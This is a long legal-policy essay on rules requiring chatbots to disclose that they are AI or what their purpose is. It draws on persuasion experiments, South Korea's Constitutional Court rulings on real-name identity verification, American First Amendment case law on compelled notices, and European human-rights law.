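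A rule requiring an AI to disclose its purpose addresses deception more directly than an AI label, because an AI can mislead people without hiding that it is an AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chatbot in the British experiment is hard to classify by that test. An automated fact-check rated 95.7 per cent of its claims as accurate, and nearly everyone knew it was an AI, but it had instructions to hide its aim. Unlike the AI label, the purpose notice revealed that aim and gave people a reason to look for what the chatbot was leaving out.

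The card halved the chatbot's influence, but a law would probably achieve less. The card disclosed the chatbot's goal, its methods and its order to keep the goal secret all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Learning about the secrecy may explain much of the drop. A deployer following a purpose rule would delete that order, leaving the notice less to reveal. Companies would also prefer one short line to a card that holds the reader for ten seconds, and the effect may fade as people get used to the notice.

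The wording will matter too. The flattery banner described a general tendency of the chatbot, while the purpose notice stated which opinion the chatbot would push. Specific warnings have worked in other settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people followed fewer of an AI's wrong medical recommendations when they learned how often it made mistakes. A vague notice that a chatbot "may contain promotional content" would probably do little.

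### Whether deployers would tell the truth

A notice stating a chatbot's purpose is reliable only if the deployer describes that purpose accurately. A Korean website could check a user's name against a credit agency's records, but no agency keeps records of what each chatbot is for. A lobby group could describe its chatbot as "here to help you explore energy policy" while instructing it to oppose wind farms. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

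An auditor could compare the notice with the chatbot's system prompt and its logged conversations. This is easiest when the purpose is written into the prompt, as it was in their experiment. If a company has trained the purpose into the model, the auditor will not find it written there and would have to question the chatbot on many subjects and look for a consistent slant. Criminals would ignore a purpose rule as readily as they ignore an AI label, but a false statement of purpose would give a prosecutor a specific lie to prove.

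Auditing every general-purpose assistant may not be worth the cost. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

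That is only one policy, and the subject may seldom have come up. A company that steered users on many subjects, or for years, might do more. But the result suggests starting with chatbots that a campaign or company uses to argue for a particular position, like Dave, where people encounter a lot of persuasion at once.

### The cost to honest campaigns

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose weakens persuasion for good causes as well as bad ones. Most of the chatbot's claims in the British experiment were accurate, so the notice mainly reduced the influence of true information selected to persuade people. A health agency's chatbot that answers vaccine myths might also lose some of its effect if it disclosed its purpose.

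*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest version of the warning reduced the correction's effect by 28 per cent, and people who saw it argued more and trusted AI less. A purpose notice might have a different effect, because it would state a fact rather than allege a bias. A rival campaign could still spread such a warning about an honest chatbot, whatever the law required.

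People who saw the purpose notice also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, whereas the AI label on its own had no such effect. A dishonest campaign would avoid these reactions by hiding its purpose, so campaigns have the same incentive to conceal that sellers have with AI labels.

Disclosure should reduce persuasion less where the purpose is already plain. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research showing that disclosure adds little when people can see that someone is trying to persuade them. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A donor who is asked for money knows the chatbot's purpose, so a charity would probably lose little by disclosing it. Campaigns that present persuasion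 as neutral information, including some public health campaigns, have the most to lose.

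## Why Korea's Constitutional Court struck the rule down

Opponents of Korea's real-name rule challenged it in court, and on 23 August 2012 the judges (eight, by Lee's count) unanimously found it unconstitutional, partly because the government could not show that it worked. A campaign that could lose half its chatbot's influence by disclosing its purpose also has good reason to challenge a disclosure requirement in court.

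### Who sued, and what the regulator answered

Three individuals and a news company brought the case. The individuals, whom the court names as Sohn, Chun and Lee, tried to reply anonymously on YouTube's Korean site and on the news sites OhmyNews and YTN in December 2009 and January 2010. They couldn't, and filed a complaint eight days after the second attempt. The court recorded that all three sites required them to verify their identity first, although Google had turned off comments on YouTube's Korean site in April 2009.

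Media Today, the news site that had to start verifying commenters in April 2010, filed its own complaint that month. Nobody had fined it, so the judges declined to rule on the penalties and examined only the duty to verify.

The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, answered that readers never saw a writer's name. It added that people who chose to post on a public board could not expect privacy there, and that the rule was meant to check identities, not to collect data.

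### Three rights, and no censorship

The judges reasoned that the constitution's guarantee of free speech includes a right to speak anonymously. They cited the court's ruling of 25 February 2010, which recognised this right but upheld identity verification on news sites during election campaigns.

The second right was press freedom, since a news site that publishes readers' opinions depends on readers being free to give them. The judges treated Media Today's lost business as a lesser matter. The third right was control over one's personal data. In their view, the state limits this right whenever it makes a company collect or keep identifying information, even if nothing leaks.

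Sohn and the others also called the rule prior censorship. Korea's constitution forbids censorship outright, so if the judges had agreed, they would have struck the rule down without weighing its benefits against its harms. They rejected the claim because censorship requires a state agent to examine speech and block some of it. Under the real-name rule, anyone who verified their identity could post anything, and no site had to remove a post because of its content.

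### The four stages of proportionality review

Korean proportionality review has four stages, and the real-name rule passed the first two. The judges accepted that reducing abuse, libel and illegal posts was a legitimate aim. They also accepted that identity verification was a suitable way to pursue it, because writers who know they can be found should be more careful, and victims need to identify a writer in order to sue. At this stage they did not ask whether writers had become more careful.

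The third stage asks whether the state could have reached its aim with a lighter restriction. The judges thought that it could:

- Investigators could trace abusive writers through their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Someone using another person's computer might escape, but so might someone who verified with another person's registration number.
- Victims could ask a site to delete or temporarily block a post, and the regulator could order a site to stop carrying illegal material.
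- Courts could award damages or punish the writer.

The judges believed that enforcing existing laws properly would deter abuse better than identity verification did. They noted that the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan managed without a comparable rule.

The judges also found the duty broader than its purpose required. They thought the regulator's decision to exempt readers confirmed that the statute was badly drafted. They doubted that anyone could estimate traffic accurately enough to decide which sites had to verify users' identities, and they objected to the open-ended storage of records. They concluded that the state had put investigators' convenience first and was treating citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

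At the fourth stage, the judges weighed what the public gained against what users and websites lost. They required clear evidence of public benefit from anyone who restricts speech in advance, and they found none. Korean users could go to foreign sites, which left Korean companies at a disadvantage. The judges wrote that a national rule so different from other countries' rules was easy to avoid, and that its aim had become an "empty slogan". The regulator's own research also showed no significant fall in abusive posts.

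The court weighed the rule's benefits against the speech it would discourage. Most users don't know exactly what the law forbids, so those who have to hand over a name and number may decide a comment isn't worth the risk. Foreigners and Koreans abroad without a registration number could not post. The stored data could leak, or the police could ask for it and use it for another purpose.

### How good the evidence was

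The only research the judges mentioned was the regulator's. According to Global Voices, the regulator found that 13.9 per cent of messages on internet forums were malicious in 2007, and that the share was 0.9 percentage points lower in 2008.

That comparison probably understates the rule's effect, because the rule began in late July 2007. If the 2007 figure covers the whole year, the rule was already in force for about five months of it. If the rule also cut abuse by a fixed amount from the start, the difference between the two yearly averages would be only seven twelfths of that cut, and the full effect would be about 1.5 points. The portal forum's posts suggest a similar fall in swearing, of a point or two.

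The 1.5-point drop is small, and without a comparison group nobody can be sure that the rule caused it. The judges were therefore right that the government had not proved a significant benefit. But their ruling does not prove that verification did nothing, and researchers had found that abusive replies became rarer on one site.

The judges had less evidence for the harms. They stated as fact that the rule drove users to foreign sites but gave no figures, and the figures that exist mostly measure where Koreans watched videos. They called self-censorship highly probable without citing a survey or a count of posts. They discussed the risk of leaks without mentioning their best example, the 2011 breach.

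The court required the government to prove the rule's benefit without requiring opponents to prove its harm. That was reasonable, since nobody can count the comments people decided not to write. But the ruling depended heavily on this burden of proof, and a government with better data might have had more success.

*Anonymity, Privacy, and Expressive Equality* (2015) argues that the Court was too cautious and missed the main harm, which is that identity checks burden vulnerable groups more than others. On that view, verification would violate their rights even if it reduced abuse.

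The government had been planning to drop the rule since 2011, which may help explain why the judges were unanimous. They later split over narrower rules that the state still wanted.

The Court was less protective of users in another case that day. The civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD) had backed a challenge to the law that let investigators obtain users' identity data without a judge's approval. The Court dismissed the challenge because the provision had no binding force, according to PSPD's *Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration*. Websites no longer had to build identity databases, but the police could still ask for any data the sites kept.

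### Elections and public message boards

The Court has ruled on identity verification at least five times.

| Ruling | Where users had to verify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | News sites, when posting about parties or candidates during campaigns | Upheld |
| August 2012 | All large websites with public message boards | Struck down unanimously |
| July 2015 | News sites during campaigns | Upheld, 5–4 |
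| January 2021 | News sites during campaigns | Struck down, 6–3 |
| December 2022 | Message boards of public institutions | Upheld, 5–4 |

Legislators did not amend the election rule after the 2012 ruling, even though the National Election Commission asked them to. Daum complained to the Court in 2013, after the authorities penalised it for letting people post political comments without verification. In 2015 five judges upheld the rule, reasoning that false rumours on trusted news sites could spread fast enough to distort an election and that, even with verification, readers could not see who had written a comment (HeraldK, *Court backs election law on 'real-name' online posting*). The four dissenters thought speech needed the most protection during campaigns.

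By 2021 every justice from the 2015 bench had been replaced, and the new majority largely agreed with the 2015 dissenters. The Constitutional Court of Korea found that people would censor themselves for fear of political retaliation, and that sites had to delete comments from anyone who posted despite that fear without verifying their identity. The majority added that the state relied on an abstract possibility that verification would reduce unlawful posts, rather than on concrete risks.

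The three dissenters stressed that the rule was narrow. It applied only to posts for or against a party or candidate, made on news sites during campaigns. They thought that news sites owed the public more care at election time and that false claims could cause harm before discussion corrected them.

Striking down a law takes six votes, as Choi notes in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*, and exactly six justices voted to strike down the election rule.

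The 2022 case began when a man could not post straight away on the message boards of the National Human Rights Commission and a Seoul district office. The five judges in the Constitutional Court's majority held that such boards deal with public matters, are open to everyone and lose credibility if they fill up with abuse. They also reasoned that people could criticise public bodies anonymously elsewhere, and that these bodies did not have to run message boards.

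The dissenters argued that the boards' public character was instead a reason to protect anonymity more strongly than on private boards, because anonymity matters most to people who criticise the state. They added that where a public body needed to know who was writing, for example to handle a complaint, the law on complaints or petitions could provide for identification.

The same nine judges decided the 2021 and 2022 cases, so at least two who struck down the election rule upheld the one for public boards. They probably gave weight to how much anonymous speech remained possible. Someone who refused to verify their identity on a district office's board could still criticise the office on a portal, but the general rule closed most of the large Korean boards to that person. The election rule left less room for anonymous speech than the public-board rule and more than the general rule, which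 may be why the Court changed its mind about it.

The Court also applied a stricter test to alternatives in 2022 than in 2012. In 2012 it held that deletion, damages and prosecution were sufficient. In 2022, Choi reports, it held that the same remedies would not serve the purpose "to the same extent" as checking identities in advance. Few alternatives can pass that test. The Court had faulted the government in 2012 for having no evidence that verification reduces abuse, and the summary of the 2022 ruling cites none.

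*Critical consideration of freedom of anonymous expression* (2024), a Korean law article, proposes a clearer distinction, with anonymity protected as fully as possible against the state and less strongly between private individuals. By that standard, the public-board ruling was a mistake.

### What has come back since

The 2012 ruling limits only what the state can require. In *A Study on Alternatives according to Unconstitutional Adjudication of Restrictive Identification system*, Kim Min-ho (2013) argued that a site may still choose to verify its users. Samsung went further in August 2026 by showing employees' names beside their posts on a previously anonymous internal message board, as Kwon (2026) reported for iNews24. Samsung cited abuse of anonymity and a new internet law.

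Legislators keep proposing narrower kinds of identification. Koo's *Promoting Internet Semi-Real Name System with 'Comment IP and ID Disclosure'* describes a December 2020 bill that would have shown commenters' IDs and IP addresses. A 2025 bill targeted foreign influence. Open Net Korea opposed it in *Not a 'Nationality Display in Comments Law'* (2025), saying it would make services track their users' locations.

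A bill of 5 February 2026 would come closest to reviving the old rule. It would make platforms verify nationality and block foreigners' comments on political news during election periods. Open Net Korea's *Legislation Driven by Anti-Foreigner Sentiment in the Name of Elections* (2026) points out that large numbers of Koreans would have to prove their nationality before commenting. The bill's chances in court have probably worsened. Jang (2026) reports in the newspaper Segye Ilbo that on 26 November 2026 the Court used proportionality review against laws that limited the political speech of voters, candidates and resident foreigners.

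Another bill, introduced on 22 June 2026, would require age verification for AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilisation* (2026). Like the American laws on companion chatbots, it is meant to protect children.

The law that Samsung cited relies instead on penalties after the fact, the kind of remedy that the judges preferred in 2012. Since July 2026 it has allowed punitive damages over illegal and false information and required big platforms to act against both. DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026) reported that the National Assembly passed it by 170 votes to 3 in December 2025, with many opposition members boycotting the vote. The National Assembly's research service has warned that the penalties could also make people censor themselves, according to Seo (2026) in iNews24. The Court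 dismissed one complaint against the law in July without considering its merits, Hong (2026) reported in Segye Ilbo.

### What the reasoning means for AI labels

None of these rulings concerned a duty to reveal that a speaker is a machine. If a company challenged the notice required by South Korea's AI Framework Act, the judges would presumably apply the same four-stage test, but to a different burden.

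The anonymity argument would be weak against a chatbot label, which identifies no one and requires no user data. A company could still object to the state dictating its words, a compelled-speech argument that the judges did not have to consider in 2012.

The same demand for proof would apply to AI labels, and the outcome would depend on the law's stated aim. If the aim is for people to know they are talking to an AI, the government can test whether they do. If the aim is to protect them from manipulation, the government would have to explain why an AI label did not change a chatbot's influence in the British experiment. The government is more likely to be able to prove that a law works if its aim is modest.

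The argument about foreign sites would be weaker against AI labels than it was against identity verification in 2012. The judges then saw mandatory verification as rare abroad, whereas the EU, China and several American states also require AI notices. But judges could still object that labelling rules burden honest companies while criminals ignore them, much as the 2012 judges sympathised with Korean sites competing against YouTube.

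The argument for punishment afterwards is also weaker for bots. A person insulted online knows it and can complain, but someone deceived by a chatbot may never find out, which favours a notice in advance. The complainant in the 2022 case suggested a kind of label as the milder option, one that would let readers tell verified posts from unverified ones.

A lawful business that labels its sales bot may lose customers, but the judges gave little weight to Media Today's lost income. They would probably give more weight to the burden of purpose disclosure if every deployer had to give a name. Someone who runs a bot to criticise the government would then have to identify themselves, and the 2021 majority's concern about retaliation would apply directly. A law could reduce this risk by requiring names only from companies and registered campaigns.

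Enforcing AI labels could bring back the old identity rule. If a law made platforms remove every unlabelled bot, a cautious platform might ask everyone to prove they are human before posting, perhaps with an identity document, because software cannot reliably tell bots from people. The election rule similarly required news sites to delete political comments that lacked a verification mark. Placing the duty on the people who run bots avoids this, because human users have nothing to prove.

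## Free-speech limits on making bots identify themselves

A chatbot notice avoids the Korean judges' main objection because it doesn't reveal anyone's identity. An American company could still challenge a law requiring the notice, because the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee also limits the government's power to make people and companies say things.

Nobody seems to have challenged a bot-disclosure law on free-speech grounds as of early December 2026, although California's SB 1001 has been in force since 2019 and New York's companion-chatbot law since 2025. The best guide is therefore how judges have ruled on other compelled notices, such as those about prices, abortion, election advertising and AI training data.

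### Three tests for compelled speech

American judges use three main tests for these laws, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out.

| Test | When judges use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates what someone must say, and no easier test applies | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
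| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, especially restrictions on it | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, going no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about the seller's goods or services | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*, so the choice of test often decides the case.

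The leading example of strict treatment is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached charities. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it changed the content of charities' appeals and because the state could have published the figures itself. But the Court added in a footnote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals.

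An AI interaction label resembles the disclosure in the footnote, since it tells listeners what kind of speaker they are dealing with. Purpose disclosure can come closer to the requirement the Court rejected. The notice in the British persuasion experiment, like the fundraising figures, gave people a reason to resist the appeal just before they heard it.

The easier test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure because a seller has little First Amendment interest in withholding accurate information from customers.

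In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court narrowed that test. California required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to tell clients about state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to that notice because abortion is controversial and the centres did not provide those services. Unlicensed centres had to say that they were not licensed medical facilities, a plain fact about the speaker, much like "I am an AI". This second notice failed even under *Zauderer*, because the state had not shown that anyone was confused and because a billboard with a two-word slogan would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

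So a court can strike down even a true, simple notice if it is too long or if the state can't point to a real problem. Legislators defending a chatbot notice have better evidence than California had, including the British survey in which most respondents had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI.

### How judges have treated similar notices

The most useful precedent concerns a New York law that requires businesses to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" when they use customers' data to set personalised prices. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued, and Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reproduces his reasoning.

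Rakoff applied *Zauderer*. He found the notice factual because only businesses that set personalised prices had to show it. The retailers argued that it suggested danger to customers, but he called this speculation and noted that they had not identified a misleading word in it. He also held that a notice doesn't become controversial because a company would prefer not to give it, or because people are arguing about algorithms in general. The retailers could still tell customers that personalised pricing was good.

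Almost all of this would apply to "You are chatting with an AI". But the retailers have appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists the case as pending. The Second Circuit, which is hearing the appeal, ruled in August 2026 against a New York City law that made delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional, US appeals court rules* (2026) reports that the judges objected to making the apps disclose information about their customers and not just about their own services. A chatbot notice describes only the company's own service.

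West Coast judges have been less willing to uphold disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny because they saw these reports as opinions on political questions, not commercial speech. California later settled with X. But a federal judge in New York rejected X's challenge to a similar law in August 2026, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*.

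The first challenge to a disclosure law specifically for AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of the data they used, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law for now. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare products. But he hesitated to apply *Zauderer* outside its original setting of misleading advertising, and used the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

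Required health warnings have done worse in court than required product facts. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring social media companies to tell minors how using their platforms affects health (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). A year later the industry group NetChoice sued New York over its own social media warnings (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

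The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction over climate reports in November 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

Sokhansanj and Arnold see a pattern in recent cases, although no court has made it a formal rule. Judges tend to accept notices that tell customers how a product works and distrust notices that call the product harmful or adopt the government's view of it. An AI interaction label is the first kind of notice, and one of the simplest a state could write.

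### The sales bot

A disclosure rule is easiest for the state to defend in the case of Jenna, the invented furniture-shop agent with a stock photograph of a woman. The bot is there to sell sofas, so its messages to customers are commercial speech, and the notice is a short factual statement about the shop's own service.

Even on its narrowest reading, which limits it to correcting misleading commercial speech, *Zauderer* would probably allow a law requiring disclosure for Jenna, since the bot's name and photograph invite customers to believe it is human. Such a requirement is harder to defend when a shop's bot is plainly a bot. Maine's law avoids this problem because it applies only where a reasonable person would be misled, though that condition also makes it harder to enforce.

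The shop's best argument would be that customers are prejudiced against bots. The 2019 sales calls would give the shop better evidence than the speculation that Rakoff rejected. But the notice would still be true, and customers are entitled to prefer a human seller for reasons the shop thinks are bad. I can't see a court striking down a one-line notice on this ground, but the argument might succeed against a large banner that interrupted every reply.

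SB 1001 should be safer still, because it requires knowing deception, and the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

### The political bot

"Dave", the campaign chatbot posing as a retired neighbour, is a much harder case. Voters are not customers, so the campaign could argue that neither commercial-speech test applies. Political speech also has the strongest protection in American law, including when the speaker is anonymous.

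The main precedent on anonymity is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address. The Supreme Court struck down the law, holding that authors may choose anonymity whether they fear retaliation or just want privacy.

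A label saying that Dave is a bot would leave his operator anonymous, so *McIntyre* doesn't directly protect him. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend money on campaigns, the Court also upheld rules requiring election advertisements to name their sponsors, because voters benefit from knowing who is speaking.

In *Regulating Bot Speech*, an early study of bot disclosure and free speech, Lamo and Calo (2019) thought that a state could justify requiring labels on bots used for electioneering. They doubted that it could justify them for every bot that talks about politics, since the interest in fair elections doesn't extend that far and the line between election messages and other political speech is blurred. They also thought labels were poorly suited to the harm, because thousands of labeled bots can still make a candidate look popular or flood a discussion with nonsense.

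The duty is also more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge if it falls on websites. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland made sites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors, including newspapers, publish details of the political advertisements they carried. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit held that this violated the newspapers' First Amendment rights. The judges noted that the law fit the problem poorly because it covered paid advertisements, while Russian operatives had relied heavily on unpaid posts. Google had stopped taking political advertisements in Maryland in response to the law, much as it had switched off YouTube uploads in Korea.

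A labeling requirement can fail in court because the label is too large, as happened with a California law on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of candidates. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, and California passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes. Satirists could comply by adding a label in lettering as large as any other text in the video. Judge John Mendez found that the label would fill the screen and drown out the joke, and he blocked most of the law in October 2024.

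In his preliminary ruling, the judge left in force a requirement for a spoken notice in audio-only recordings, repeated at least every two minutes, because he thought it reasonable. In August 2025 he ruled against the law in a final judgment. California appealed, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed a brief asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold his decision.

In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana also ruled for a political committee accused of breaking that state's deepfake law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

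To enforce a deepfake law, officials must decide whether a video misleads people about a candidate, whereas a label saying "automated account" applies whatever the account says. A state law requiring campaigns to put that label on bots they use to seek votes would have a reasonable chance in court. The state could also require the sponsor's name, following *Citizens United*. If it also required the campaign to disclose that the bot had instructions to change the voter's mind, the campaign would have a strong argument against that requirement under *Riley*.

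SB 1001's election clause is more open to a free-speech challenge than its sales clause because it singles out speech meant to influence votes. *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review comment on the law, recommends widening the sales clause so that lawmakers don't appear to be targeting political content.

### The companion chatbot

Mira, the subscription "AI friend", is a product, and a notice that it is not human describes it accurately. A court that followed Rakoff would probably uphold New York's notice at the start of a conversation easily. The company could argue that its adult users already know what Mira is. That is a serious argument under *NIFLA*, because the state has to show that the notice addresses a real problem.

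The same objection applies more strongly to New York's three-hour reminder, though one sentence every three hours is a small burden. The state would have to explain what the reminder achieves for people who already know they are talking to an AI, and nobody has yet run a trial that could answer this. The state has a better case for children, since it can argue that they are more likely to forget.

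The notice that Mira is an AI should also be easier to defend than a warning about her effects. California's SB 243 makes operators disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That disclosure is closer to the Colorado warning, because it is a judgement about risk that a company could dispute with its own experts.

Bans on what a chatbot may claim need a separate defence because they restrict speech instead of adding to it. Stopping Mira from claiming to a child to be human prevents a plain falsehood. Stopping her from claiming to be conscious, as California's SB 1119 will do, is harder to justify as preventing falsehood, because philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI could be conscious. California could instead argue that such claims, true or not, make children dependent on the product.

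### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. The parties settled before a higher court ruled. OpenAI has since invoked the First Amendment in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) reports that companies compare chatbot replies to video games, which courts protect as speech, and that critics respond that a program predicting likely words does not intend to communicate anything.

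Two 2026 rulings on other software differed on whether its output was speech. In August a judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds, treating personalised feeds for minors as a "mirror" of their own interests and not as speech (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). In September Judge Valerie Caproni held that rent recommendations were commercial speech even though software generated them, but she called the case a close call (Devlin, 2026, in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws*).

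Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output should count as speech because the alternative lets the government decide what an AI may tell people. That concern is serious when a law bans particular answers, but it matters much less for a label, because the state is making the company speak. The company can bring a compelled-speech claim whether or not its chatbot's replies are protected, just as a sofa maker can object to the wording on a sofa's label. Even if the replies are protected, the label doesn't stop the chatbot from giving any of them.

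### The critic who has to prove she is human

Lamo and Calo's most important objection is that enforcing a label law could force people to reveal their identities. The law covers only bots, so somebody has to decide which accounts are bots. If the authorities mistake a person for a bot, she may have to prove that she is human, and the obvious way to do that is to show who she is.

Their example is an eccentric Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician. A fuller version might run like this:

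1. A woman who works for the city posts as "HarbourWatch". She replies to the mayor's supporters with much the same complaint about a building contract, often within minutes.
2. The mayor, who is seeking re-election, tells a prosecutor that HarbourWatch is an unlabelled bot trying to influence a vote.
3. The prosecutor can't tell from the posts, so she asks the platform for the account's registration details.
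4. The woman can let the platform hand over her name, or come forward to prove that she wrote the posts herself.
5. The prosecutor drops the case. The woman has broken no law, but officials now know her name, and it may reach the mayor, who is in effect her employer.

HarbourWatch is now worse off than a Korean commenter was under the real-name rule. Korean websites normally kept a commenter's name private unless a post led to a complaint. Under the bot law, a complaint against HarbourWatch need not allege that she wrote anything unlawful. A politician could use such a law to identify a critic, and other critics who heard about it might stop posting.

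In 2019 Lamo and Calo thought the problem was manageable for the time being, because people could usually prove they were human by holding a conversation. They warned that this would stop working as bots improved, and it has. They also foresaw bots that would call in a human when challenged, so even a live video call would prove little about who wrote the earlier posts.

Automatic detection would make such mistakes common. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 50,000 of them unlabelled bots, and its software catches 90 per cent of the bots but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the humans. It would flag 45,000 bots and 19,000 people, so about three in ten of the flagged accounts would belong to humans. (The numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when most accounts are human.)

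A platform facing penalties would have little reason to examine 64,000 accounts carefully. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that loosely drafted labelling laws could silence the people they are meant to protect. It mentions proposals that would have made platforms review suspected bots and quickly label or remove them. Lamo and Calo add that a platform might ban all bots, including harmless and artistic ones, to avoid these disputes.

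### Ways to protect the misidentified human

Putting the duty on deployers answers most of Lamo and Calo's objection for commercial chatbots, since an inspector can find out who runs Jenna or Mira by starting from the shop or the app. It doesn't help with HarbourWatch, because the prosecutor doesn't know whether that account has a deployer.

An intent requirement helps a little more. Under SB 1001, the prosecutor would need evidence of deliberate deception, which fast, repetitive posting does not provide. The requirement also protects artists such as the creators of @MagicRealismBot, an example from Lamo and Calo. Readers of that account may enjoy not knowing whether a human writes the stories. But evidence of intent is usually hard to find until investigators know who the operator is, so a strict intent requirement would also protect many real bots.

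Judges could decide when investigators get a name. In many defamation cases, American courts unmask an anonymous writer only after the person suing has notified the writer, identified the offending statements and produced evidence for every part of the claim. The judge then weighs the harm to each side. Legislators could put the same steps in a bot law and let a judge examine proof of humanity in private, so that the mayor never sees it. Without these rules, HarbourWatch might get less protection, since Lamo and Calo describe a 2017 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit let a grand jury unmask anonymous reviewers on the website Glassdoor.

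A technical answer is to let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. A trusted body checks once that somebody is a real person and gives them a digital credential. Their phone can then send a website a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. Lamo and Calo suggested that platforms or a trusted third party could certify people in a similar way, but pointed out that a prosecutor would not have to accept the result. A statute could fix this by treating a valid proof as conclusive.

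The remaining difficulties resemble those of Korea's real-name rule. Somebody would first have to check people's identities, probably with official documents, and people without the right documents would be left out, as foreigners were in Korea. People could also lend or sell their credentials, just as Korean wrongdoers used other people's registration numbers. A credential shows that a human holds the account, but not that the human writes the posts.

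I would therefore keep credentials voluntary, as a defence for people suspected of being bots. Requiring every user to have one to post without a bot label would bring back a form of state identity verification, though with much better privacy than Korea's. A law limited to known deployers and to bots that investigators can trace through a campaign's or company's spending would miss some anonymous bots, but that seems worth accepting to keep HarbourWatch anonymous.

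### European law

European judges apply no general presumption that a compelled notice is unlawful. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law, serve a legitimate aim and are necessary in a democratic society. States have more latitude over commercial speech than over political speech. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld health warnings covering 65 per cent of cigarette packs, so requiring a line of text in a chat window should raise little legal difficulty.

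Anonymity gets limited protection. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), politicians wanted a newspaper to identify people who had insulted them in comments on its website. The newspaper had deleted comments but refused to disclose the writers' details, and the Austrian courts ordered it to hand them over. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10 because the Austrian courts had not properly weighed the politicians' interests against the value of anonymous political debate. Readers saw only screen names, and the Court treated this as anonymity worth protecting even though the newspaper knew who had registered.

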